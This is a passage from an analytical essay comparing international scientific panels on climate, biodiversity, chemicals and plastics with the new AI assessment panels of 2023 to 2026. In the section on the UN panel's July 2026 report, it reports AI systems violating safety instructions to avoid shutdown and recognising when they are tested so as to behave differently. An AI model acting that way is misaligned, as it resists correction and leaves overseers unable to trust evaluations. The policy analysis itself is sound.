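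The IPCC decides by consensus among its member states, which let a minority hold up the timetable for almost three years. The same rule had helped to make the IPCC's findings hard for governments to disown. Both the governments that wanted the reports sooner and those that wanted them later acted as though the reports would affect the 2028 talks. They postponed the decision again, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, although Skea had said that they had to agree by the end of 2026 for the reports to be published in time for the stocktake.

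## Biodiversity and chemicals since 1992: panels before and after treaties

The IPCC was already at work when states negotiated the climate convention, so the climate record cannot be used to tell what they would have accepted without the panel. On biodiversity, states adopted a treaty first and created a panel twenty years later. On toxic chemicals, they agreed to several treaties after one-off assessments and founded a general panel only in 2025.

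| Subject | First global assessment | Treaty | Standing expert body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity | 1995 | 1992 | IPBES, 2012 |
| Mercury | 2002 | 2013 | None when states agreed to the treaty |
| Persistent organic pollutants | 1995 | 2001 | The treaty's own committee, 2005 |
| Plastics | By 2021 | Under negotiation since 2022 | None |

### The Global Biodiversity Assessment

States signed the Convention on Biological Diversity at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. It aims to conserve the variety of life, to use it sustainably and to share fairly the benefits of genetic resources, such as plants that yield drugs. Parties must write national strategies and report on what they do. Most of the other duties apply only "as far as possible and as appropriate". No international assessment preceded the treaty. Developing countries wanted it to recognise their control over the genetic resources on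 their territory, which foreign companies had been using without payment. This demand probably shaped the text more than any estimate of extinctions.

UNEP started the Global Biodiversity Assessment the following year, and around 1,500 scientists wrote or reviewed it. The report, published in 1995, was more than 1,100 pages long. It estimated that species had recently been dying out at 50 to 100 times the natural rate.

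The assessment had little visible effect on the convention. The treaty's parties had not asked for it, and it did not address any decision they were about to make. Governments had not negotiated its summary, so no delegation had a reason to defend it. Frank Biermann's study for the Harvard project found that Indian experts and officials, few of whom had taken part in the assessment, made little use of it. Nobody seriously disputed the quality of the science, so in the Harvard researchers' terms the assessment was credible but lacked salience and legitimacy.

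The parties relied for advice on a committee that the convention had set up. Its members represented governments, and its meetings came to resemble rehearsals for the main negotiations.

### What governments wanted from IPBES

The idea of a separate panel goes back to the 2003 G8 summit in Evian, France, according to a review published by the body that eventually resulted, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). In 2005 the French president, Jacques Chirac, called for a biodiversity counterpart to the IPCC. That same year about 1,360 experts completed the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, which was larger and better known than the 1995 study, but no permanent body existed to update it.

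European governments and many scientists wanted regular assessments as authoritative as the IPCC's. Many developing countries were wary of a panel in which Northern scientists would judge how they used their own forests and fisheries. They asked for help with training and research, and for control over the panel's agenda. Others doubted that the convention needed a second advisory body. Governments met three times under UNEP between 2008 and 2010 before agreeing on a platform with four tasks: assessing knowledge, encouraging new research, developing tools for policymakers and building capacity in countries with few specialists. In April 2012, 94 governments founded it in Panama City.

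None of the four tasks involves preparing a treaty. IDDRI, a French policy institute, listed questions it thought needed an international synthesis, such as how spending on conservation compares with incentives that harm the environment, and which kinds of conservation policy work. These questions are about carrying out commitments governments have already made.

IPBES reports go through much the same procedure as the IPCC's. A scientific committee of 25 people, five from each UN region, chooses the authors from nominees of governments and other organizations. Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the underlying chapters without negotiating their text. This procedure gives governments a share in the findings, which they lacked in 1995. The United States has since given up its share, because President Trump's order of January 2026 also covered IPBES (IISD, 2026).

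### One million species

In May 2019, representatives of 132 governments meeting in Paris approved the summary of the IPBES Global Assessment. Its best-known finding was that about one million animal and plant species face extinction, many of them within decades.

Nobody has counted a million threatened species, since most species do not yet have names. The authors extrapolated from the groups that biologists have studied well, in which about a quarter of species are threatened on average. For insects, where the evidence is much poorer, they assumed a tenth. They took the world to have about 8.1 million animal and plant species, 5.5 million of them insects:

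2.6 million × 0.25 + 5.5 million × 0.10 = 1.2 million

They rounded this down. Nearly half of the total depends on the assumption about insects. If the true share were 5 per cent, the total would be about 900,000, so the headline figure does not depend much on the exact share.

The assessment also put extinction rates at tens to hundreds of times the average of the past ten million years. The 1995 assessment had found similar rates, but the 2019 report made headlines around the world and ministers quoted it for years. The findings alone can hardly explain the difference. IPBES had a number that was easy to repeat and that governments had approved, and it published when the convention's parties were about to negotiate new targets.

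They had decided to do so before they saw the report. Their existing targets, adopted in Aichi, Japan, in 2010, ran out in 2020, and in November 2018 they set up a process to replace them. The IPBES assessment therefore cannot have caused the negotiations, though IPBES members had timed it to inform them.

### The Kunming-Montreal framework

After delays caused by the pandemic, the parties adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework in December 2022. It has four goals for 2050 and 23 targets for 2030. Its opening section cites the Global Assessment's estimate that around a million species face extinction and its list of the five main direct causes of nature's decline. The first eight targets largely follow that list.

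| Direct cause, largest first | Main targets for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Changes in the use of land and sea | Conserve 30 per cent of land and of sea; have 30 per cent of degraded areas under restoration |
| Hunting, fishing and other direct exploitation | Make the use, harvesting and trade of wild species sustainable, safe and legal |
| Climate change | Minimize its effects on biodiversity |
| Pollution | Halve the excess nutrients lost to the environment and the overall risk from pesticides |
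| Invasive species | Halve the rate at which they arrive and establish themselves |

Target 4, on halting human-induced extinctions of threatened species, also draws on the assessment. IPBES had stressed the economic causes behind the direct causes of biodiversity loss, and the later targets on subsidies, business and consumption draw more loosely on that finding.

Most of the numerical targets in the Kunming-Montreal biodiversity framework came from outside IPBES. Campaigners and a coalition of governments led by Costa Rica and France had promoted the 30 per cent figure for protected areas, which IPBES had not proposed. The target of cutting harmful subsidies by $500 billion a year matches an OECD estimate of how much governments spend on them. The parties agreed to halve the spread of invasive species nine months before IPBES finished its special report on that subject. IPBES thus had more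 influence over which problems the framework covers than over how much governments promised to do about them.

None of the 23 targets is legally binding, because the framework is a decision of the parties rather than a protocol. A government that protects 20 per cent of its land instead of 30 does not break any treaty. The parties are still bound by the convention's older duties to plan and report. Some targets also have binding versions in domestic law. For example, a 2024 European Union regulation requires restoration measures on at least a fifth of the EU's land and a fifth of its sea by 2030.

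In 2010, before IPBES existed, the parties adopted the Aichi targets, which aimed to protect 17 per cent of land and 10 per cent of the sea and to restore 15 per cent of degraded ecosystems. In 2022, with the panel in place, they raised all three figures to 30 per cent and added common indicators and a global review. The new targets, like the old ones, are not legally binding. The convention's binding protocols, on trade in genetically modified organisms (2000) and on access to genetic resources (2010), both predate IPBES.

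IPBES did not take the place of binding rules, since hardly any government was pressing for binding limits on habitat loss before 2012. But the case counts against the strong version of the claim about consensus, because governments approved a finding that a million species were at risk and three years later chose targets they could miss without legal consequence.

The first global review of the framework took place in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Its evidence came from a separate report on what countries were doing, which found the world off track to meet the 23 targets, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The parties responded with the Yerevan Pathway, a list of priorities that includes addressing harmful subsidies and giving developing countries more support.

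### Attempts to measure the effect of IPBES

*Review of the first work programme of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform* (Bridgewater, Rosales and colleagues, 2019) evaluates the early years of IPBES, which completed seven assessments between 2014 and 2018. The ten outside reviewers were asked, among other things, to judge how well the panel connected science with policy. The version of the review that IPBES prepared for its governments credits the panel with considerable achievements in advancing knowledge, despite an overcommitted program and a budget too small for it. The review does not estimate how much policy would have differed without the panel.

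IPBES also keeps a public database of cases in which someone used its work. The clearest early case is its 2016 report on pollinators. Later that year, several governments led by the Netherlands formed a coalition to protect pollinators, and members promised national strategies. But the database records only successes. To measure the panel's effect, researchers would need to compare countries or subjects that IPBES assessed with similar ones that it did not, and no such comparison appears to exist. Comparing the 2010 and 2022 targets is a crude substitute, because public concern and the consequences of inaction also changed in those twelve years.

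### Mercury from 2002 to 2013

Mercury came closer to the sequence that advocates of panels have in mind. Doctors had known for decades that it damages the brain. In the 1950s a chemical factory in the Japanese city of Minamata discharged mercury into the bay and poisoned thousands of people who ate the fish. But most governments treated mercury as a local problem to be solved at the factory or the mine.

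In 2001 UNEP's Governing Council, a body of member states, asked for a global assessment of mercury, which UNEP published in December 2002. Burning coal and small-scale gold mining, among other sources, release mercury into the air, and winds carry it around the world. Microbes in water then convert some of it into methylmercury, which builds up in fish. Emissions on one continent could therefore contaminate a country on another. This knowledge gave governments a reason for an international agreement. Dimitrov thought they lacked similar knowledge about deforestation.

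The Governing Council accepted in 2003 that mercury caused enough harm worldwide to justify further international action. Norway, Switzerland and later the European Union wanted a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary partnerships, in which governments and companies would cooperate on particular uses of mercury. China and India also opposed binding rules. The council endorsed partnerships in 2005. It was still divided in 2007, and set up a working group to examine voluntary and binding options.

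In February 2009, less than a month after Barack Obama became president, the US delegation told the Governing Council in Nairobi that it now supported a binding treaty on mercury. China and India dropped their opposition within days, and the council agreed to open negotiations. No new scientific finding explains the timing. As a senator, Obama had sponsored a law, passed in 2008, that banned American mercury exports from 2013, and the European Union had adopted a similar ban. As with CFCs, governments that were restricting a substance at home had an interest in seeing others do the same.

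States finished the text in January 2013 and signed the Minamata Convention that October. How strict its duties are depends on the source.

| Source of mercury | Duty |
|---|---|
| New mercury mines | Banned |
| Existing mercury mines | Must close within 15 years of the treaty taking effect for the country |
| Batteries, thermometers, some lamps and cosmetics | No manufacture or trade after 2020, with exemptions |
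| New coal-fired power stations | Must use the best available techniques, with no national cap on emissions |
| Small-scale gold mining | Governments must take steps to reduce mercury use and, where it is significant, write a national plan |

Small-scale gold mining is the largest source of mercury emissions to the air, and coal is among the next largest. But the Minamata Convention is strictest about products such as thermometers, for which good substitutes already existed. The United States became the first country to join, a month after the signing. The Obama administration did not ask the Senate for approval because it concluded that existing American law already met the treaty's obligations.

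Mercury fits the weak version of the claim well. A global assessment came first, governments formally accepted its main finding, and binding rules followed. Mercury also fits the strong version if "sooner or later" can mean eleven years. But governments took six years after accepting the finding to decide to negotiate, and they did so after an American election. If the election had gone the other way, the assessment would probably have led to partnerships alone. There was also no permanent panel. UNEP commissioned a report on one substance for a council that had asked a specific question.

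### How states chose the first persistent organic pollutants

Persistent organic pollutants are toxic, carbon-based chemicals that break down slowly, travel long distances and accumulate in animals. They include DDT, an insecticide, and PCBs, oily liquids once common in electrical equipment. In the 1980s researchers found about five times as much PCB in the breast milk of Inuit women in northern Quebec as in that of women in southern Quebec, although nobody made or used the chemicals in quantity near the Inuit women. The Inuit women had eaten contaminated fish and marine mammals.

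Canada and Sweden took the problem to the European and North American convention on air pollution, which also dealt with acid rain. Experts there screened more than a hundred substances for persistence, toxicity and other properties. In a 2003 article on these assessments, Henrik Selin and Noelle Eckley found that science and politics were mixed at each stage of the selection. The experts had to choose a cut-off for each property, and a small change could add or remove a chemical that some country still produced. Governments then decided which high-scoring substances to negotiate about. The regional protocol of 1998 covers sixteen substances.

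The global treaty began with a shorter list. In May 1995 UNEP's Governing Council named twelve substances and asked for an assessment of them. All twelve are among the sixteen in the regional protocol, and the four left out included lindane, an insecticide which was still widely used. Most of the twelve were pesticides and industrial chemicals that rich countries had already banned or restricted. By 1996 the experts had reported that the evidence justified international action. The council called for negotiations in 1997, and states signed the Stockholm Convention in May 2001.

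The regional work made the global treaty possible, but the global assessment could not have produced a different list of chemicals, because governments had written the list before asking for the assessment. The process was therefore less science-first than these dates suggest. The assessment confirmed that these twelve chemicals deserved a treaty. Selin and Eckley also show that the earlier, more technical screening involved political choices.

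### The Stockholm Convention's review committee

Any party to the convention can propose adding a chemical. A committee of 31 experts nominated by governments first checks the proposed chemical against numerical criteria. For example, a chemical counts as persistent if its half-life is more than two months in water or six months in soil. It counts as accumulating in living things if its concentration in fish or other aquatic species is more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water.

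If a substance passes, the committee writes a risk profile and decides whether global action is warranted. Under the treaty, a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal at this point. The committee then examines substitutes, costs and possible exemptions, and makes a recommendation to the parties, who make the final decision. A new listing binds each party after a year unless it opts out, although some countries have arranged to be bound only if they opt in.

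The parties had extended the list from 12 entries to 37 by 2025. The case of endosulfan, an insecticide India produced in large quantities, shows how the procedure works when a country objects strongly. The European Union proposed listing the chemical in 2007. India disputed the evidence, so the committee voted, which it had previously avoided. In 2011 the parties listed endosulfan by consensus, after India had obtained exemptions for a range of crops and the prospect of financial help.

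The Rotterdam Convention of 1998, a sister treaty with a similar committee, has had less success. It requires exporters of listed chemicals to respect an importing government's decision on whether to accept them, but does not ban any chemicals. Its experts recommended listing chrysotile asbestos, which causes cancer, and the parties first considered this in 2006. Listing requires consensus, and a few countries that mine or use asbestos, including Russia and Kazakhstan, have repeatedly blocked it. Under the Stockholm Convention, the parties can add a chemical by a three-quarters majority if consensus fails. They seldom vote, but a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to bargain over exemptions instead of refusing outright. The voting rule probably matters more here than the quality of the science, since the harm from asbestos is better established than that from many substances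 on the Stockholm list.

### The panel on chemicals, waste and pollution

These treaties cover a small part of the subject. Companies use about 350,000 chemicals, and most have little or no safety data, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026). In 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, which includes every UN member, decided to create a science panel for chemicals, waste and pollution. Governments founded it in Punta del Este, Uruguay, in June 2025, twenty-four years after the Stockholm Convention and twelve after the Minamata Convention. They gave it five functions, including producing assessments, watching for new problems and building capacity (Geneva Environment Network's *Science for Delivering the Global Framework on Chemicals*).

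The panel has not yet assessed anything. Its first plenary meeting, in Geneva in February 2026, ended without an agenda, a budget fund or a location for its secretariat. Delegates got through twelve of the fifty rules of procedure they had to agree on. Some proposals, such as one that heads of state should sign the delegates' credentials, surprised even experienced negotiators.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin traces much of the deadlock to one dispute. Eastern European countries had nominated more candidates than they had seats on the panel's governing bureau, and Russia would not accept a vote that its nominee might lose. Borrowing the Environment Assembly's rules would have allowed such a vote, so Russia and several other countries insisted that the panel finish its own rules first. The Bulletin says it is unclear whether geopolitics, economic interests or a wish to weaken research on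 pollution was to blame. Governments that dislike regulation would have little reason to obstruct the panel if they saw it as a convenient substitute for regulation, but a dispute over a seat is weak evidence of whether they see it that way.

Ninety member states attended an informal meeting on the rules that the chair, Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez of Chile, held in Bangkok in early October. The interim secretariat has scheduled an online briefing on the meeting for 14 December, according to the Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting*. No date for resuming the first session had appeared by early December. One observer in Geneva thought the first assessments could "very ambitiously" be ready in 2030.

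### The plastics negotiations

At the same session in 2022, the Environment Assembly called for a binding treaty on plastic pollution. Governments began negotiating without waiting for the chemicals panel or creating a panel for plastics. Negotiators have relied on a global assessment of marine litter and plastic pollution that UNEP published in 2021, on scattered studies, and on scientists who attend as observers.

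The plastics treaty talks began in the second half of 2022 and were meant to end in 2024. They failed in Busan, South Korea, that December and again in Geneva in August 2025. The chair resigned, and in February 2026 delegates chose the Chilean diplomat Julio Cordano after two rounds of secret voting, IISD reported. Cordano has since met heads of delegation informally in Nairobi and Bangkok. The next formal session will run from 13 to 24 March 2027, according to *One Year Since the Plastics Treaty Talks Collapsed. Has Anything Changed?* (2026), by the campaign group Trash Hero.

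About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of plastic production. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production and want the treaty to focus on waste. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that Cordano has written a guide to the negotiations, which includes optional wording to exclude production, or levels of production, from the treaty. Environmental groups accuse Cordano of favoring the industry, and Cordano replies that everyone has to be able to accept the result. Heads of delegation plan to discuss the guide in the second week of December.

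Both camps accept that plastic pollution is a serious problem, but they disagree about whether countries that sell oil and plastic should have to sell less. A scientific panel could not settle that dispute, so the lack of one is not the main reason for the deadlock. The 2022 mandate refers to the "full life cycle" of plastics, but this has not resolved the dispute because governments disagree about what it covers (World Economic Forum (2025)).

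Expert advice could help more with the additives and other chemicals in plastics. Cordano's guide includes an option to phase out products that contain chemicals of concern, and negotiators would need a way to identify those chemicals. The Stockholm committee shows that a treaty can leave such a list to experts and start with the few substances governments already agree on. The new chemicals panel would be an obvious source of advice, but it will not have a work program by March.

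## Scientific panels on AI from 2018 to 2026

By the summer of 2026, two international panels were reporting on AI, but governments had accepted no binding global limits on it. One panel writes the International AI Safety Report, which began with a British summit in 2023. The United Nations created the other in 2025. Canada and France had announced a similar panel in 2018, but it became a different kind of organization.

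### The Canadian-French plan and the proposals of 2023

In December 2018 Canada and France announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modeled on the IPCC. They hoped to launch it through the G7. The United States at first refused to join because officials in the first Trump administration feared that the panel would encourage heavy regulation and duplicate work at the OECD. By the time the United States joined in May 2020, the plan had become the Global Partnership on AI. Fifteen founding members launched the partnership the following month, with a secretariat at the OECD.

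Experts in the partnership worked on projects about subjects such as data governance and the future of work. They did not write regular assessments for governments, though such assessments had been the main reason to copy the IPCC. In 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's AI program. Some opponents of a panel also expected scientific advice to lead to regulation, which was part of the reason the United States objected.

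The idea returned in 2023, after ChatGPT had brought AI to the attention of heads of government. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023) compared four bodies that governments might create. A Commission on Frontier AI would seek expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of the most capable systems. A second body would set standards and could monitor whether countries followed them, so the commission would have no regulatory role of its own. A third would spread access to the technology, and a fourth would run joint safety research. The IPCC had started with decades of climate research, but Ho and colleagues warned that the commission would have little research on advanced AI to review. They suggested that it might have to hold workshops and publish research agendas to encourage more. That October, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues proposed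 their own IPCC-like panel.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two short updates followed in autumn 2025 because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report to keep up.

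The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), appeared in February with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

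The report reviews the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and how well safeguards work. Its authors may use research that has not been peer reviewed. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that they judge a source by its originality, impact and openness about its methods and limitations. Using unreviewed research lets them cite findings that are only weeks old, but readers have to rely more on the authors' judgement than they would with an IPCC report.

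### What the General Assembly asked its panel to do

A group of advisers to the Secretary-General first recommended the UN panel, according to Minkara of the UN's information center in Washington. Governments endorsed the idea in 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. They settled the details in the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325.

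The resolution gives the panel forty members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends forty people for the Assembly to appoint. Governments can nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General only has to give their nominations "due consideration". No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio holds the first post and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa the second.

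The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It must publish one summary report a year and can add briefs on narrower subjects. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could therefore report that outside auditors find dangerous flaws that companies miss, but it could not tell states to require audits.

Each year the panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days that the same resolution created. Governments, companies and other groups discuss AI there, and the co-chairs write a summary. The resolution does not give the Dialogue power to adopt rules. Governments can also give the panel their views up to twice a year in the General Assembly, but they have no right to approve or change its report.

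### The vote on the members

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025. In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list of members, which the Secretary-General had drawn from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

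The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer quotes an American official, Lovelace, as saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. Lovelace also objected that the selection had not been transparent.

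The resolution gives the panel no regulatory authority, so the American objection, like the one to the 2018 plan, makes most sense as a concern about what might follow. Two American scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel despite their government's vote.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the member nominated by Russia because of his links to a state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to agree on how they would weigh evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack expertise and equipment) as a core issue.

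### The preliminary report of July 2026

The forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than sixty meetings online. The panel's (2026) main warning was that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It cited a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI systems could complete had been doubling every four to seven months.

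Control over AI was also highly concentrated. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025. Most of the 118 countries that took no part in major discussions on AI governance were in the global South.

The panel was most worried about agents, AI systems that plan and act toward a goal with little human supervision. In laboratory tests, some systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models were also getting better at recognizing when they were being tested, so a system that behaved well in a test might behave differently in use. The panel reported that there were no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It said the gap between capabilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic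 outcomes" but did not estimate how likely such outcomes were.

On several other subjects the panel could describe some effects but not draw a general conclusion.

| Subject | What studies had found | What the panel could not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Employment fell by roughly 15 per cent, in relative terms, among Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations; a Danish study found almost no effect | What happens to employment overall |
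| Productivity | Gains in well-defined writing, coding and consulting work | Whether these gains add up across an economy |
| Biological weapons | AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous agents | How large the risk from non-state groups is |
| Governance | More than 40 types of instrument exist | Whether they work |

The members described the report as a "broad consensus" and did not expect every member to endorse every point. Unlike the IPCC, they did not grade their findings on a fixed scale of likelihood. Readers can see that the evidence on jobs is mixed, but without such a scale they cannot compare the panel's confidence that AI will disrupt employment with its confidence that people could lose control of AI agents. The panel had only three months, and much of the research it reviewed was new.

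In the governance section, the panel found that existing instruments were fragmented, mostly operated within companies and rarely measured results. It wrote that a balanced approach would combine binding legislation with softer measures such as technical standards and voluntary commitments. It described a UN-based platform for talks between governments, scientists and AI developers as "one promising option", but did not propose a treaty or an international regulator in that section.

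The panel came close to prescribing policy in a few places. It wrote, for example, that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and that the arrival of agents "demands action". The IPCC's government delegates would probably have disputed both phrases. Members of the UN panel could keep them because they did not need anyone's approval, but that also makes it easier for a government that disagrees to dismiss the statements as the opinions of forty individuals.

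Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the panel's report for defining AI as machines that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who build them. Salvaggio argues that policies based on this definition could overlook who is accountable. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but less fair of the report as a whole. Elsewhere the panel pointed out that private companies make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and it blamed much of the harm from AI persuasion on design choices.

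### Evidence that arrives too late

The panel took the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report. Governments can make rules now, while the evidence is weak, or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late to prevent the harm.

Negotiators faced a version of this problem with long-lived CFCs, but chlorine destroyed ozone the same way in 1987 as in 1974, so earlier research remained useful. AI systems change while scientists study them. If researchers need a year to establish how a model affects its users, the developer may have replaced it by the time they publish.

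At the doubling times in the panel's report, the length of tasks would more than triple between one annual report and the next if it doubled every seven months, and grow eightfold if it doubled every four. Over a six-year IPCC cycle, even the slower rate would increase it more than a thousandfold. The trend may not last that long, but a panel that worked at the IPCC's pace would often be describing systems that nobody used any more.

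The panel also reported that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI models, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in sixteen months. At that pace, a score quoted in an annual report can be out of date before the next report appears.

The panel considered the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It pointed to tests of AI systems on realistic tasks, continued monitoring after release, and public records of incidents. These methods shorten the delay between a change in the technology and evidence of its effects, but governments still have to decide how much evidence is enough. Early rules can also be a poor fit for the next generation of AI. For example, the panel wrote that institutions built to oversee static models were unsuited to agents.

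The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also saves time by publishing thematic briefs. It published the first on 21 September, about a security breach by AI agents that summer. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), members released an unedited version so that world leaders would have it during their annual week of meetings in New York. In November the panel published a brief on how countries can build their own AI capacity, the subject China had asked it to treat as a core issue. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarizes that brief.

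### The Geneva dialogue and the plans for 2027

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the preliminary report came out. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The program in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* scheduled one hour for the panel to present its findings before the ministers spoke.

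The co-chairs later identified four areas in which they thought views were converging, as the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes:

- AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks;
- gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit;
- human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life;
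- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

All four are consistent with the panel's report, but none includes its central warning that safeguards are falling behind. Governments already agreed with most of these points before the panel existed. Developing countries, for example, had made capacity-building a priority when they negotiated resolution 79/325. The Dialogue therefore provides only weak evidence that the report changed anyone's position, although it was a two-day meeting held five days after publication, so the report had little time to influence it. Guterres went further than the co-chairs in his speech, naming safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities, IISD reports.

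The panel's first comprehensive report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Resolution 79/325 also requires the co-chairs of that meeting to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about which areas of AI governance should come first. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that starts in September 2027. In that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue.

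### Differences from the IPCC

Bommasani and many others treat the IPCC as the model for scientific advice on AI, but neither AI panel works much like it.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 195 states, which nominate authors | Independent experts, advised by nominees of 29 countries and three organizations | 40 individuals appointed by the General Assembly |
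| Final say over the text | Governments, for the summary | The experts | The 40 members |
| Time between main reports | Five to seven years | About one year | One year |
| Access to company data | Little needed for most of its work | What companies publish or share | What companies publish or share |

The last row may matter most, because much of the important evidence about an AI model is inside the company that built it, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that even government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share, and that companies largely design the tests themselves. Assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill". Resolution 79/325 gives the panel no power to demand information. The ozone treaty's technical panel could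 not compel companies either, but companies cooperated because they needed its help to meet binding limits.

The AI panels are much faster than the IPCC mainly because they do not have to negotiate with governments. The UN's panel on chemicals, which does have a plenary of states, could not finish its rules of procedure at its first meeting. Members of the UN's AI panel had written a report within four months of their first meeting. However, the International Court of Justice could rely on IPCC reports in 2025 because states on every side of the case accepted them. No government has formally accepted the findings of the UN's AI panel.

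### Independence and political legitimacy

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that people stop trusting a scientific panel's work if governments interfere too much, but governments may ignore the results if they have no part in producing them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he describes how the IPCC and IPBES address both problems by giving governments and scientists separate roles.

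A plenary of member states decides the rules of procedure for the IPCC and IPBES. Developing countries wanted a modest version of this government oversight for the AI panel. They asked that governments be able to give the panel administrative guidance, and they asked for a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not specify who would write the panel's rules of procedure.

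Nearly all governments agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Oweke doubts that it can be, because four of its forty members work mainly for large American ones. These four may also know more than the other members about how companies build and test AI. The ozone treaty's technical panel handled a similar conflict by choosing engineers from rival firms who could check one another. The four members on the AI panel probably have too little expertise in common to do the same, because the panel covers everything from farming to cybersecurity.

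The history of other panels partly supports Oweke's concern about legitimacy. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 was scientifically respectable, but governments had little part in it and made little use of it. The UN panel is in a better position, because governments asked for its reports and scheduled a meeting to hear them. More government involvement may not help at present, because the United States opposes the panel's existence, and the IPCC's timetable dispute shows how long a few determined governments can hold up a body that works by consensus.

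### One panel, several panels or a conference

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argued in 2024 that no single body could do everything governments wanted from a scientific assessment of AI. Including more countries would build political support but slow the work. Covering every subject that mattered to someone would make a report less coherent. Using only peer-reviewed research would make the report more rigorous but exclude the newest information, much of which companies hold.

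Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports. The UN would lead a broad one over several years, with member states closely involved. Independent scientists would write a narrower report each year on the risks of advanced AI, under another host such as the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes. Governments followed half of this advice. The yearly safety report continued, but the UN also chose a fast report by independent scientists, so neither report involves governments in the way that Pouget and colleagues thought would make them willing to act. They had also warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might weaken the material on risk, but the UN's preliminary report covers the dangers of AI agents prominently.

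Having two panels is also less of a check than it might be, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel repeatedly cited the International AI Safety Report, including for the evidence dilemma. A government should not count agreement between them as two independent findings.

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, distinguishes generating evidence, synthesizing it and forming a consensus about it, and he thinks both kinds of report leave out the last step. Thousands of researchers generate evidence, and he considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available. But the report mostly records where experts already agree, and he found no established process for AI researchers to work out their disagreements. He wrote this before the UN panel formed.

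Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take on this work. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and the conference already has online systems for reviewing and debating papers. As in the IPCC, participants would reach agreement through repeated discussion instead of voting, use standard terms for uncertainty and record dissenting views. Bommasani accepts that AI researchers will not agree about everything.

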